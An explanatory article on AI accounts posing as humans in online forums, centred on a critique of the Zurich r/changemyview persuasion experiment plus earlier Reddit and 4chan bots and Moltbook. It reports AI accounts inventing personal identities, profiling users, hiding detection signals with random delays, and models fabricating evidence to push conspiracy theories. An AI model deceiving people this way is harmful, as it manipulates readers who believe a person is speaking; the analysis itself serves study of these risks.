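# Undisclosed AI Participants in Online Communities and Public Deliberation

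## What counts as an undisclosed AI participant

An undisclosed AI participant is an account or group member whose contributions come from an AI system while the other participants believe a person writes them. Operators, the people or organisations that set up these accounts and give them their aims, have put them into internet forums, group discussions, public consultations and opinion surveys. In the best-known case, an experiment described in the draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit debating forum, from November 2024 to March 2025. They told nobody on the forum until they had finished.

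### How an AI system runs an account

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text. *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, an early account of one such model, says that all the model does is predict what text comes next after the text it is given. If that text is a forum post and an instruction to disagree with it, a likely continuation is the sort of reply a forum user would write. Developers now also train models to follow instructions and hold conversations, but the models still produce text in this way.

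An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out actions for it, since a model on its own cannot open web pages or publish anything. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) lists the typical parts of an agent built with OpenClaw, a framework that operators used widely in early 2026: a language model from any of several companies, a schedule, a text file that sets the agent's identity and objectives, and memory files that carry over between sessions. According to Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, the agent starts up every four hours or more, browses the site, posts or comments if its instructions call for it, and goes dormant again. The identity file is the natural place for a persona (an invented age, job, life story and set of opinions), which an operator can change by rewriting a few lines of ordinary English.

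An operator can also paste the model's text into the comment box by hand instead of using an agent, and other users see the same comment either way.

### The first cases

In the autumn of 2020, an account named thegentlemetre began answering questions on r/AskReddit, a forum with more than 30 million users. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote the answers, at a rate of one post a minute for over a week, according to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020). The subjects included suicide, according to The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week*, and a post about homeless people living in elevator shafts received hundreds of upvotes. The speed of the replies led to the account's discovery. Gizmodo reported that long replies sometimes appeared within a minute of the question. After another user expressed disbelief at this, the writer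 Philip Winston read through the posts and recognised GPT-3's style.

GPT-4chan followed in 2022. The engineer Yannic Kilcher trained a model on posts from /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, and used it to post on the same board. Fortune (2022) reported that ten bots made 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of all posts on /pol/ in that time. Input reported that Kilcher had bought a $20 pass that exempts its holder from the site's test for human users. The posts carried the flag of the Seychelles, and their number made people suspicious. The Next Web's *AI chatbot trained on 4chan pol automates bigotry at scale* describes users who blamed undercover government officials. Input reported that one user thought the poster must be real because it had mentioned a "wife".

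The decisive clue was a run of empty replies. People on /pol/ often post a picture without any words, and the model had learned to leave out the words but could not attach a picture. Users worked this out after a few days, according to *Automated Trolling*, a University of Pittsburgh case study, and Kilcher then adjusted the bots and sent them back in. Fortune found that people on the board kept accusing each other of being bots even after he had withdrawn them for good. The Gradient collected reactions from other AI researchers, who thought it unethical to have let the model interact with users at all.

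Speed, volume and blank posts were the main signs that exposed these accounts, and an operator can easily fix all of them. The Zurich researchers, for example, had their software wait a random 10 to 180 minutes before posting a reply, which hides the speed that first drew attention to thegentlemetre.

### Three conditions

Whether this deserves a special name depends on what people use forums for. A forum is a site where users post messages on a topic and others reply, mostly under pseudonyms. Much of the talk is idle, but some is deliberation, in which people exchange reasons to form a judgement or reach a decision together. r/changemyview exists for deliberation. A user posts an opinion and invites others to change it, every direct reply must challenge some part of that opinion, and the user awards a "delta" to a comment that succeeds. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’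 that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, quotes one of the forum's moderators, Logan MacGregor, who had given up most other social media and valued the forum as "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas".

An account is an undisclosed AI participant, then, when all of the following hold:

1. An AI system writes its contributions.
2. The other participants take the author for a person.
3. It matters to them that the author is a person.

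An AI counts as writing a post if it supplies the substance (the claims, reasons and anecdotes) rather than only correcting the spelling, even if a person supervises it. The operator does not have to lie for others to mistake the AI for a person. Where nearly everyone is a person, others will assume the AI is one too if the operator says nothing.

People disagree about whether it should matter at all that an author is human. In the comments on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), one reader objected that a comment's effect comes from its words, not its source, especially on Reddit, where everybody is pseudonymous. Another replied that his willingness to change his mind depended on feeling that he was talking to a person, since an AI system's "single Black parent" might not reflect any actual single Black parent.

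The objection is fair for bare argument, since a valid inference is still valid when a machine produces it. But much of what people post in forums is testimony, which gives readers a reason to believe something only if somebody had the experience described. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, one of the Zurich accounts claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen the effects of a certain way of talking about men and women there. If no such worker exists, the comment loses most of its weight as evidence. Pseudonymity doesn't change this, because readers of a pseudonymous post still assume that a person wrote it, even though they don't know who.

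The definition depends on what the participants care about, which r/changemyview had made explicit. Its moderators, writing in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), called the forum a "decidedly human space", and its rules banned undisclosed AI-generated content. On a board without such a rule, what users care about has to be inferred from their conduct. /pol/ has no such ethos, yet its users opened whole threads to find out who or what was posting. By contrast, someone who wants a train time from an automated service has no reason to care who typed it.

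### Bots, sockpuppets and labels

Most news reports call all of these accounts bots, which blurs several distinctions. Nieman Lab (2022) defines a bot as an account that software controls at least in part, a fake account as one that impersonates a person, and a spammer as one that mass-produces unsolicited promotion. An account can be any one of these or all three. Older, scripted bots publish text that a programmer wrote in advance or that a fixed rule assembles, such as a notice that a newspaper has altered a headline. They can pass for people at a glance, but they can't answer an unexpected question. A language model can, so an AI account can stay in an argument for several rounds.

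Sockpuppets are several accounts that one human runs under different names. The personas are false, but a human being has written every word, so they fall outside the definition. (An operator with a language model can keep far more of them going at once, and at that point the sockpuppets become undisclosed AI participants and the operation becomes a coordinated campaign.)

Whether an AI participant is undisclosed depends on what its audience knows, not on the software itself. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes ArgumentBot, a language-model program that raised arguments the group had not yet considered. Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing whether AI should be used in healthcare. The program joined some of them as "Alex", some as "Alex (Moderator)", and others as "Alex (AI Moderator)" or "Alex (AI Participant)", and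 it had the same job under every name. Alex was a declared bot when the name included "AI", but under the bare name it was an undisclosed AI participant to anyone who thought it was a person.

### Hard cases

Someone who writes a comment and has an AI system correct the grammar is not an undisclosed AI participant. Researchers routinely use AI this way and declare it. *Echoes of Norms* (2026), for example, states in its acknowledgements that AI helped only with language polishing and grammar checking, and that the authors made all decisions about content and take full responsibility for it. A rough test is whether the poster would have had the same thing to say without the AI system, even if they had worded it less well. If so, the poster is the author.

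The test does not clearly settle the case of a person who asks a model for arguments against a view, picks the one that seems best and posts it unedited. The reasons came from the model, but the person has adopted them and can answer for them. Other users mistakenly think the person wrote the comment, though they are right that a person endorses it. This case is probably very common, and it seems better to treat it as borderline than to force a classification.

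Human approval looks similar but is a different case. The Zurich researchers reviewed every comment before it went up. *AI bots broke Reddit rules in controversial persuasion test*, drawing on 404 Media's reporting, quotes their view that it was therefore "inaccurate and potentially misleading" to consider the accounts bots. They may be right if a bot must post with no human involvement, but the accounts were bots if partial control by software is enough, as Nieman Lab has it. That dispute is about who posted the comments, and the people on the forum had a different concern. In the note that the moderators published, the researchers state that they "did not write any comments", and their own draft calls the accounts "semi-automated" and "AI-powered". They screened the comments for harm but did not adopt the opinions as their own, and they could not have adopted the life stories. An approver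 of this kind is an operator who can veto comments, and all three conditions still hold. The forum's rule, as the moderators state it, covered undisclosed AI-generated content as well as bots, so the accounts would have broken it even if they were not bots.

It is unclear whether an account counts as undisclosed if it identifies itself as AI only in its profile. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a YouTube account whose description introduced it as "An AI Sleuth agent" that checks the facts in videos. The account commented under videos on diet culture and on the "manosphere", online communities concerned with masculinity. YouTube removed many of its first comments, probably as spam. The researchers suspected that the links in the comments or the open admission of being an AI bot had led to the removals. They also thought the admission, in the comments and the profile, had very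 likely put some users off.

Suppose an account identifies itself as AI in its profile but not in its comments. Most people read only the thread, so they would not know unless they clicked through to the profile. Disclosure means telling the people affected before or during the exchange, so a notice they never see does not count. For those readers the account is an undisclosed AI participant, even though its operator has hidden nothing. In Twitter's *The secret world of good bots*, a developer named Kolbeck recalls people asking her automated account how it could reply to every post and whether it had a life. She welcomed a visible label because of this confusion.

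Human participants can also be mistaken for AI. In *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot*, Graham and Carlon (2026) studied Reddit users who posted the mushroom emoji en masse as an in-group behaviour. They use "botting" to mean repetitive posting, whether manual, partly automated or fully automated, and argue that the line between human and automated posting is less sharp than platforms suppose. That is a good reason not to infer an AI author from repetitive posting. Authorship still matters, though, because someone who pastes the same emoji hundreds of times is still a human participant. Yoel Roth, who worked on site integrity at Twitter, warned that dismissing people one disagrees with as bots dehumanises them.

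### Moltbook, where people posed as AI

Moltbook, a forum resembling Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. It reversed the usual rule by admitting only AI agents as participants, while humans were supposed to watch. Within days, its agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and announcing the end of humanity, and screenshots spread worldwide.

Some of the "agents" on Moltbook were people. *AI or human?*, by Desmarais, reports that Peter Girnus, an American product manager, posed as "Agent #847,291" and wrote one of the site's most viral posts, a manifesto promising the end of the age of humans. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that anyone could publish as an "agent" by sending the site a simple request, and that Moltbook had no means of checking whether an agent was an AI system or a human with a script. Wiz also found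 an unsecured database that listed about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million registered agents, or some 88 agents each. These figures describe account ownership and do not show how many posts people typed.

Li tried to distinguish autonomous agents from human-influenced ones by the timing of their posts, reasoning that an agent on a schedule should post at more even intervals than one that a person keeps prompting. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length, so a lower result means more regular posting. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classes as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li classes as human-influenced. None of the six viral themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

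These percentages deserve some caution. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* describes most Moltbook agents as running autonomously. Li's main check on the method is a 44-hour shutdown, after which every account had to log in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, and Li attributes this to their owners being available to reconnect them. But Li also explains a later surge of accounts with regular timing by saying that scheduled agents needed no manual reconnection, which contradicts the first explanation. More importantly, irregular timing shows at most that a person intervened. If the owner told the agent to post immediately and the model composed the text, an AI system still wrote it.

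Moltbook therefore had plenty of deception but, on the definition above, next to no undisclosed AI participants. Girnus was not an AI system, and the site advertised its real agents as AI. The case also separates two questions that people often confuse: whether a machine wrote a post and whether it was acting on its own. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes MIT Technology Review's description of the bot-written posts as "more puppetry than autonomy". In one of Li's counts, four accounts produced 32.4% of the comments, nearly all on a single day. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li infers that one person controlled them, although the comments varied enough in content that there may have been more than one controller. *When Agents Talk* (2026) likens a Moltbook agent to a "programmable persona", because a human-written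 file determines what it believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. If such an agent spreads spam or manipulation, the operator's file is the place to look for the intention.

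## The r/changemyview experiment and what it measured

r/changemyview attracts persuasion researchers because its original posters announce when an argument has changed their minds, which forum users rarely do elsewhere. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected more than 20,000 of its discussions for *Winning Arguments* and described the forum's rules. The original poster must state a view and the reasons for it in at least 500 characters, then reply promptly to challengers. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and must explain how and why it did. A bot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard. In about 70% of discussions with at least ten replies from challengers, the original poster gave no delta.

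A delta is a coarse measure of persuasion. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes posters who abandon their view, posters who qualify it, and posters who merely concede a good point, but a commenter can earn the same delta from any of them. A sample thread in the Zurich draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, shows a mild case. A poster believed that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more. One commenter predicted resentment between departments, and the poster gave a delta in thanks for "factors that I previously ignored", while still defending the idea against someone else in the same thread.

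Deltas can also miss persuasion. *Change My View?* notes that they almost certainly understate small shifts, and they record nothing about people who read a thread without posting. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) lists a similar limitation of its own data, which reduce a spectrum of belief change to yes or no. These limitations don't rule out using deltas to compare AI comments with human ones, since both are measured in the same crude way, but a persuasive rate of 18% does not mean that 18% of posters changed sides.

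### The pipeline

The researchers built a chain of AI models that took in new posts and produced one comment for each post it accepted.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, first filtered the posts. It used web search to decide whether someone could answer each post with knowledge from before 2024, because the oldest model in the chain was not trained on anything later. The AI accounts therefore never had to argue about recent news, while the forum's human users did.

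The software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and readability. In the generic condition, the models received only the post's title and text. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The political scientist Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, quotes the instructions for this profiling, which falsely stated that the users had consented. In the community-aligned condition, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the comments. The researchers had trained it further on comments that had won deltas so that it would learn the forum's style and unwritten norms.

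For every post, the chain produced 16 candidate replies. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B generated the replies in the generic and personalised conditions. Another model chose a winner by comparing replies in pairs in a knockout tournament. One of the accounts then posted the winning reply after a random delay centred on 15 minutes.

The team's preregistered plan, as quoted by Munger, let the reviewing researcher check a comment "before or shortly after" publication. If a comment raised ethical problems or was identifiable as AI-generated, the researcher was to delete it and drop the post from the study.

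The experiment tested a system in which three models wrote drafts, a judge kept one in sixteen, and a person could veto the result. It did not measure how persuasive any one model was when asked for a single reply.

### The results

The researchers reported commenting on 1,061 posts. They discarded all posts that were later deleted, which left 478. The table gives the persuasive rate, meaning the share of comments that received a delta. It also gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well.

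| Condition | What the writing model had | Persuasive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 0.168 | 0.12–0.23 |
| Personalised | The post and guesses about the poster | 0.180 | 0.13–0.25 |
| Community-aligned | The post and training on successful comments | 0.090 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Human baseline | – | 0.027 | 0.02–0.03 |

Only the comparisons among the AI conditions in the table are randomised. Profiling, the most discussed feature of the study, made no detectable difference. The personalised comments did 1.2 percentage points better than the generic ones. The draft does not include the size of each group, but if the groups were about equal, at 160 posts each, the margin of error on that difference is about plus or minus 8 points. An experiment of this size could easily have missed a large benefit or some harm from profiling.

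The community-aligned comments did about half as well as the others. By the same rough calculation, that gap is just large enough to be unlikely by chance, but the reason for it is unclear. Training on old winning comments may have made the replies worse, but this condition also relied on GPT-4o alone, while the others could draw on three models. The CMV Mod Team complained that using several models for different parts of the work made the findings unsound. That objection is reasonable here but much weaker for the comparison between generic and personalised comments, because both of those conditions used the same three models.

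### Why the published counts differ

Press reports gave larger totals. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments. The archive contains 1,532 comments across 1,515 discussions, according to Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026).

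The 1,061 is probably an interim figure. The researchers wrote in their draft that the experiment was "still ongoing", so the accounts presumably kept commenting after the draft's data ended. Repeat comments can't explain the gap, since the archive contains barely more comments than discussions. Two smaller factors may have contributed. Ho reports that Reddit hid the comments of 21 of the 34 accounts from other users within the first two weeks, and the researchers may have left out the hidden comments. The archive also covers five subreddits (Reddit's name for its individual forums), so some of its contents come from outside r/changemyview.

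The larger total fits the pace of posting. The researchers said that the 13 surviving accounts averaged 10 to 15 posts a day. That must be a combined figure, and it comes to about 1,200 to 1,800 posts over four months. It is unclear why the archive has 251 fewer comments than the press total.

The delta counts also need reconciling. With three groups of about 160, the published rates work out to about 27, 29 and 14 deltas. That makes 70 in total, about half of the 137. The 137 appears to be a total across the surviving accounts, which had between 6 and 12 deltas each, according to the public figures that Jaidka and Ahmed cite. That total would include deltas on posts that the researchers discarded and deltas awarded after the draft. It might also include some from users other than the original poster, because any user can award a delta.

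After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish a final paper, which might have settled these questions. The main scientific record of the experiment is therefore an extended abstract of a few pages.

### Testing "three to six times"

The researchers wrote that their AI comments achieved persuasive rates "three to six times" the human baseline, and news reports repeated the claim. The arithmetic is right, though the upper figure is slightly low, since 0.180 divided by 0.027 is 6.7. But the researchers did not randomly assign posts to an AI or a human writer. They compared their comments with whatever the forum's users happened to write, so the baseline was not a control group.

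The baseline includes only direct replies to the original post, which under the forum's rules must challenge the poster's view, and it credits a reply with a delta if one came at any point in the exchange that followed. But it still mixes carefully built arguments with quick remarks, while the AI comments had a median length of 226 words and each had been chosen over 15 other candidates. Length alone helps predict success on this forum. When Tan and colleagues paired similar replies to the same post, only one of which had won a delta, the longer reply was the winner about 60% of the time. Munger objects that the experiment controlled for neither effort nor truth, and that very few users will write as much as a language model does.

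The baseline also depends heavily on which comments and discussions it includes. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), which draws on data from the same forum, puts the typical success rate of a counterargument at 10–15%. By that standard, the generic and personalised comments did slightly better than usual and the community-aligned ones slightly worse. The two baselines can't both describe the same set of comments, and one likely reason they differ is the number of replies per thread. Tan and colleagues found that posters who give any deltas give only 1.5 on average, so the success rate per comment falls as a thread grows. A single delta is a 10% success rate among ten replies but 2.5% among forty. A ratio of AI to human success therefore means little unless both sets of comments come from the same threads, and it is unclear from the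 draft whether the baseline excludes the posts that the filter rejected.

Speed could matter as much as length. In discussions that drew at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. This held even among people commenting on the forum for the first time, so experts arriving early can't be the whole explanation. The AI accounts replied within three hours and often far sooner. A threefold advantage from arriving early would by itself account for the bottom of the "three to six" range. The experiment's researchers report that their results held when they controlled for the time between a post and its comments, and that the results were consistent across topics and levels of readability. Those checks address real objections, but the draft gives each one only a clause and no figures, and the result depends heavily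 on the timing check.

### The deleted posts

The most damaging weakness is the loss of 583 of the 1,061 posts, or 55%. These posts were deleted after the AI accounts had commented, so the deletions may be connected with how the discussions went. If moderators removed posts whose authors never came back to answer, those authors gave no deltas, and dropping their posts raises the persuasion rate without anyone else being persuaded. Some people may also have deleted their posts because the replies annoyed them. Statisticians call the problem post-treatment bias, which arises when researchers select data by something the treatment may have affected. Munger argues that it could explain the entire effect.

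A rough bound suggests that the discarded posts don't explain all of the AI comments' advantage over the baseline. If none of those posts produced a delta, the AI comments earned about 70 deltas over all 1,061 posts, or 6.6%, which is still 2.4 times the baseline. The totals reported in the press give a similar result without any assumption about deleted posts, since 137 deltas over 1,783 comments is 7.7%, or 2.8 times the baseline. However, those totals may include comments that Reddit had hidden, which could not win deltas, and deltas from bystanders, which the draft may not have counted.

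Deletions affect the human figure too. If the researchers calculated the 2.7% from surviving posts only, including the deleted ones would probably lower it, and the ratio would rise again somewhat. If they calculated it from all posts, 6.6% is the fairer comparison. They do not say in the draft which they did. In the worst case, deletions reduce the average advantage across the three conditions from about 5.4 times the baseline to 2.4 times. Munger's objection is a good one, but his conclusion goes too far. Some unknown part of the remaining 2.4 may come from length and speed.

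### The comparison with individual users

The researchers gave a better answer to the complaint about casual comments by comparing their accounts with individual people. They calculated the persuasive rate of each user who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, and classed those who had also earned at least 30 deltas as "experts". The personalised condition outperformed 99.4% of users and 98.2% of experts, the generic condition 98.7% and 96.5%, and the community-aligned condition 88.9% and 75.4%. According to the draft, changing the thresholds made no material difference.

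The comparison with experts is stronger evidence than the baseline because someone with 30 deltas is an experienced participant. But it also leaves out deleted posts. If the AI accounts' true rate were around 7%, they would rank below the community-aligned condition's current position, and at least a quarter of the experts would outperform them, unless including deleted posts also lowered the human rates.

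Munger calls the 99th-percentile claim "completely meaningless" because of the difference in effort. That seems too harsh, though it is fair if the question is whether AI argues better than a person who tries equally hard. Someone who wants to know what an operator could achieve on a forum has less reason to correct for effort, because an AI system can keep writing 16 full-length drafts for every post indefinitely. The researchers also described the result as "critically approaching thresholds that experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks". A rate of deltas on one forum, among people who had asked for counterarguments, can't support that.

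Randomisation would have removed much of this dispute. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to debate either a person or GPT-4, and varied whether the opponent had information about them. Jaidka and Ahmed report that in an earlier version of that trial, people who debated the personalised model changed their attitudes more than people who debated a human, and that the advantage shrank without personalisation. The Reddit experiment found no such difference between its personalised and generic comments, though its margins of error are too wide to rule one out.

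The Zurich researchers chose a live forum because comparable laboratory studies rely on people who know they are in an experiment and are often paid to take part. Ho quotes their argument that such studies can't show how people behave when they don't know someone is trying to persuade them. That is a real limitation, but the researchers could still have included a control group on the forum by having human writers answer a random share of the same posts, at the same length and after the same delay.

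Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, point out that the study, which ran on a live forum, had no controls for bots or trolls, and that some of the posters whose minds the AI supposedly changed may have been AI themselves. There is no way to tell how many. Such posters would distort the comparison only if they gave deltas to AI comments more readily than to human ones, which is possible but unproven.

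### What the comments contained

The archive shows what the accounts wrote, which the draft barely describes. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label all 1,532 comments one at a time according to written definitions. The labels covered whether a comment claimed an identity for its author, whether it agreed or disagreed with the poster, what kind of authority it appealed to, and whether it used reasoning that psychologists class as biased.

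The accounts claimed a personal identity in 42.9% of the comments. One account, arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy, said it had worked as a surrogate mother, and others posed as doctors, lawyers or veterans, according to The Decoder. 404 Media reprinted a comment whose supposed author recalled being a victim of statutory rape at 15. Only 3.9% of the comments cited formal credentials, while 64.7% appealed to personal experience and 74.8% to outside sources such as laws and research. The labels record only whether a comment invoked a source, not whether the source existed or supported the claim.

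The models seem to have invented identities in more than one condition, although The Decoder supposed that these identities belonged to the personalised condition. The archive does not record which condition produced each comment, but if the conditions were of similar size, personalised comments make up about a third of it, less than the 42.9% that contain invented identities. The draft also defines personalisation as guessing facts about the poster, not inventing facts about the commenter.

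Of the AI accounts' comments, 93.3% expressed disagreement with the poster and 72.6% expressed some form of agreement or concession, so most did both. Jaidka and Ahmed contrast this with earlier studies of human comments on the forum, which found agreement and disagreement in roughly equal proportions. In those studies, most comments made no appeal to authority, and those that did relied more often on personal experience than on outside sources. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the AI accounts "inverted" the human pattern. The difference in appeals to authority is striking and may well be real, but the difference in disagreement could be largely an artefact. The forum requires direct replies to a post to disagree with it, and an account that comments once per thread will write mostly direct replies, while human comments deeper in a thread are free to agree. Jaidka and Ahmed did not code human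 comments from the same threads, and they name doing so as a priority for future work.

The coding of "identity targeting" is also weak. By definition, the label covers only references to characteristics of the person being answered, and 46.1% of comments received it. But in the published examples, the words that triggered it include "Teenagers", "Eastern religions" and "American tourists", which are the subjects of the discussions rather than descriptions of the poster. The 46.1% figure is therefore poor evidence of personal targeting, as is the combined finding that identity featured in 67.2% of comments.

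The checks on the labels also varied. For identity, Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 100 cases and found no systematic errors. For agreement and authority, they relied on an earlier study's validation of the same scheme, so they did not check the labels behind the 74.8% and 93.3% figures on these comments. They checked the labels for biased reasoning most closely. Two people reviewed 400 of them, Jaidka and Ahmed rewrote the instructions to fix the errors, and the model's labels then matched the reviewers' about 95% of the time. But the reviewers corrected the model's answers instead of labelling the comments blind, and the second round used the same 400 cases. Jaidka and Ahmed call the result an upper bound.

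The most common bias, at 43.8%, was the availability heuristic, in which a vivid case stands in for evidence of how common something is. The abstract lists confirmation bias first among the prevalent biases, but it ranks fifth of eight in the counts, at 24.4%. There are no matching figures for human users, who also generalise from anecdotes. Because Jaidka and Ahmed coded only the text, they could not test whether comments with an invented life story won more deltas than comments without one.

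## What concealment adds to an AI's influence

When an AI account posing as a person changes minds, its arguments, the pose, or both may be responsible. Researchers can't separate these effects using the r/changemyview experiment because all of its accounts hid that they were AI, so nobody knows whether the same comments would have been as persuasive coming from openly labelled accounts. To measure the effect of the pose, researchers need to compare how much an AI persuades people who know what it is with how much it persuades people who think it is a person.

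### Persuasion without a disguise

The largest experiments on AI persuasion did not hide the AI. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, each instructed to persuade them of a set position. Participants read in the consent form that the study might involve a conversation with an AI model. The reported total of 76,977 participants across three studies counts some people more than once, and 42,357 different people took part.

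Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people 11.8 points closer to the position it argued for, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The effect was 10.5 points for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. A single 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, so the effect of a conversation was about 50% larger. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

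Supplying a lot of facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies the researchers tried. It moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive, and each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade, and under the instruction to use facts, the share of accurate claims from the March 2025 GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. Information about the participant added only 0.4 points, far too little for the Reddit experiment to have detected.

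An openly declared AI can present as many facts as a hidden one, so these results suggest that much of an AI's persuasiveness doesn't depend on concealment. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, where the models often argued for something false. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. The researchers did not conceal that the other party was an AI, and the consent statement warned that information in the study might be inaccurate.

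Belief in the theory still rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the standard GPT-4o argued for it, and by 13.6 points with a version whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Three newer models with permission to invent evidence raised belief more, Claude Opus 4.6 by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The researchers did not include a group without a persuasive conversation, but in similar earlier work, people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated barely changed their beliefs.

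In the experiment with the unrestricted GPT-4o, people who heard the AI argue for a conspiracy theory trusted AI more afterward, and their trust rose more than that of people the AI had argued out of one. Knowing that they were talking to a machine evidently did not make them wary.

### What the label changes

These experiments don't show how much influence the same models would have had if they had posed as humans. To find out, researchers have to keep the text or the model constant and vary only what they tell people about the author.

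*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants read short messages about policies with an AI label, a human label or no label. The messages moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, how accurate participants judged the message to be, or whether they intended to share it. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, so the result can't be explained by people overlooking the labels.

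*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison using live conversation. The researchers introduced GPT-4o as either an AI or an "expert", and it tried to talk 955 people out of a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two introductions.

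The word "expert" only implies a human, and it didn't convince everyone. In their comments afterwards, 45% of that group clearly referred to a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 to 1 in favour of no effect. But this compares a simple model with one that has six additional terms, for tone and interactions as well as for the introduction, so it doesn't measure the evidence about the introduction alone. Their better argument is that the result didn't change when they excluded the people who had detected the AI.

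In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), participants debated a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a language model. Some knew it was an AI, and others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The model had the same instructions in both cases. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points under the AI label and by 13.8 points under the human label. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they expected people to feel less defensive with a machine, but participants rated the supposed human as more neutral and less threatening.

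The 5.9-point gap is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded 87 people from the human-label group because they doubted that they had talked to a human. Judging by the statistics in the paper, about 180 people remained, so the exclusions removed roughly a third of the group. The AI-label group was not screened in the same way, so the study compared people who believed a cover story with a group that included both trusting and suspicious people. If the 87 doubters had changed their beliefs no more than the control group did, including them would cut the gap to about 1.4 points. If they had changed as much as the AI-label group, the gap would be about 4 points. Ballot and colleagues checked that the doubters resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but suspicious people can be harder to persuade even when they are similar in all three.

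Exclusions alone don't explain why the two conversation experiments disagree, because Boissin and colleagues found no effect even after excluding their own doubters. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when a topic affects them personally, as health does, and that the public has grown warier of AI since the earlier study. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested directly.

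Older studies often found a stronger penalty for AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this literature, describes experiments in which people preferred vaccine messages they thought came from human authorities, and judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But many of these studies measured what people thought of a message, not whether it had changed their minds. The two can differ, as in one study from the survey where people rated an adviser as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use and share its advice.

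Disclosure gives weak protection to people who go on to read the AI's message or talk with it. Even in the experiment where the label mattered most, an openly declared AI had more than half the effect of a disguised one. People may still have a right to know that they are talking to an AI, even though knowing doesn't make them immune to its influence.

Other kinds of information seem to help more. Costello and colleagues told the people whom the AI had misled that it might have used fabricated information, then had a second AI rebut its false claims. In the experiment with the unrestricted model, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests another possibility. People in its strongest treatment were less likely to call the model persuasive, by about 0.3 standard deviations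 (a measure of how widely scores spread), which is usually considered a small effect. This again measures opinions about persuasion, not changes of mind. Still, it would make sense if readers learned more from being told what an account is trying to achieve than from being told that software wrote its posts.

### What an operator can do only in disguise

The labelling experiments compare the same words under different labels. This is an important limitation for forums, where an operator who hides an AI can also change what it says.

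The invented life stories on r/changemyview are an example. An account labelled as AI can't credibly claim to have been a surrogate mother, so an honest version of the comment would have to leave that story out. To measure what concealment adds here, researchers would have to compare an undisclosed AI that is free to invent a life story with a disclosed AI that argues as well as it can without one. None of the labelling experiments above made this comparison.

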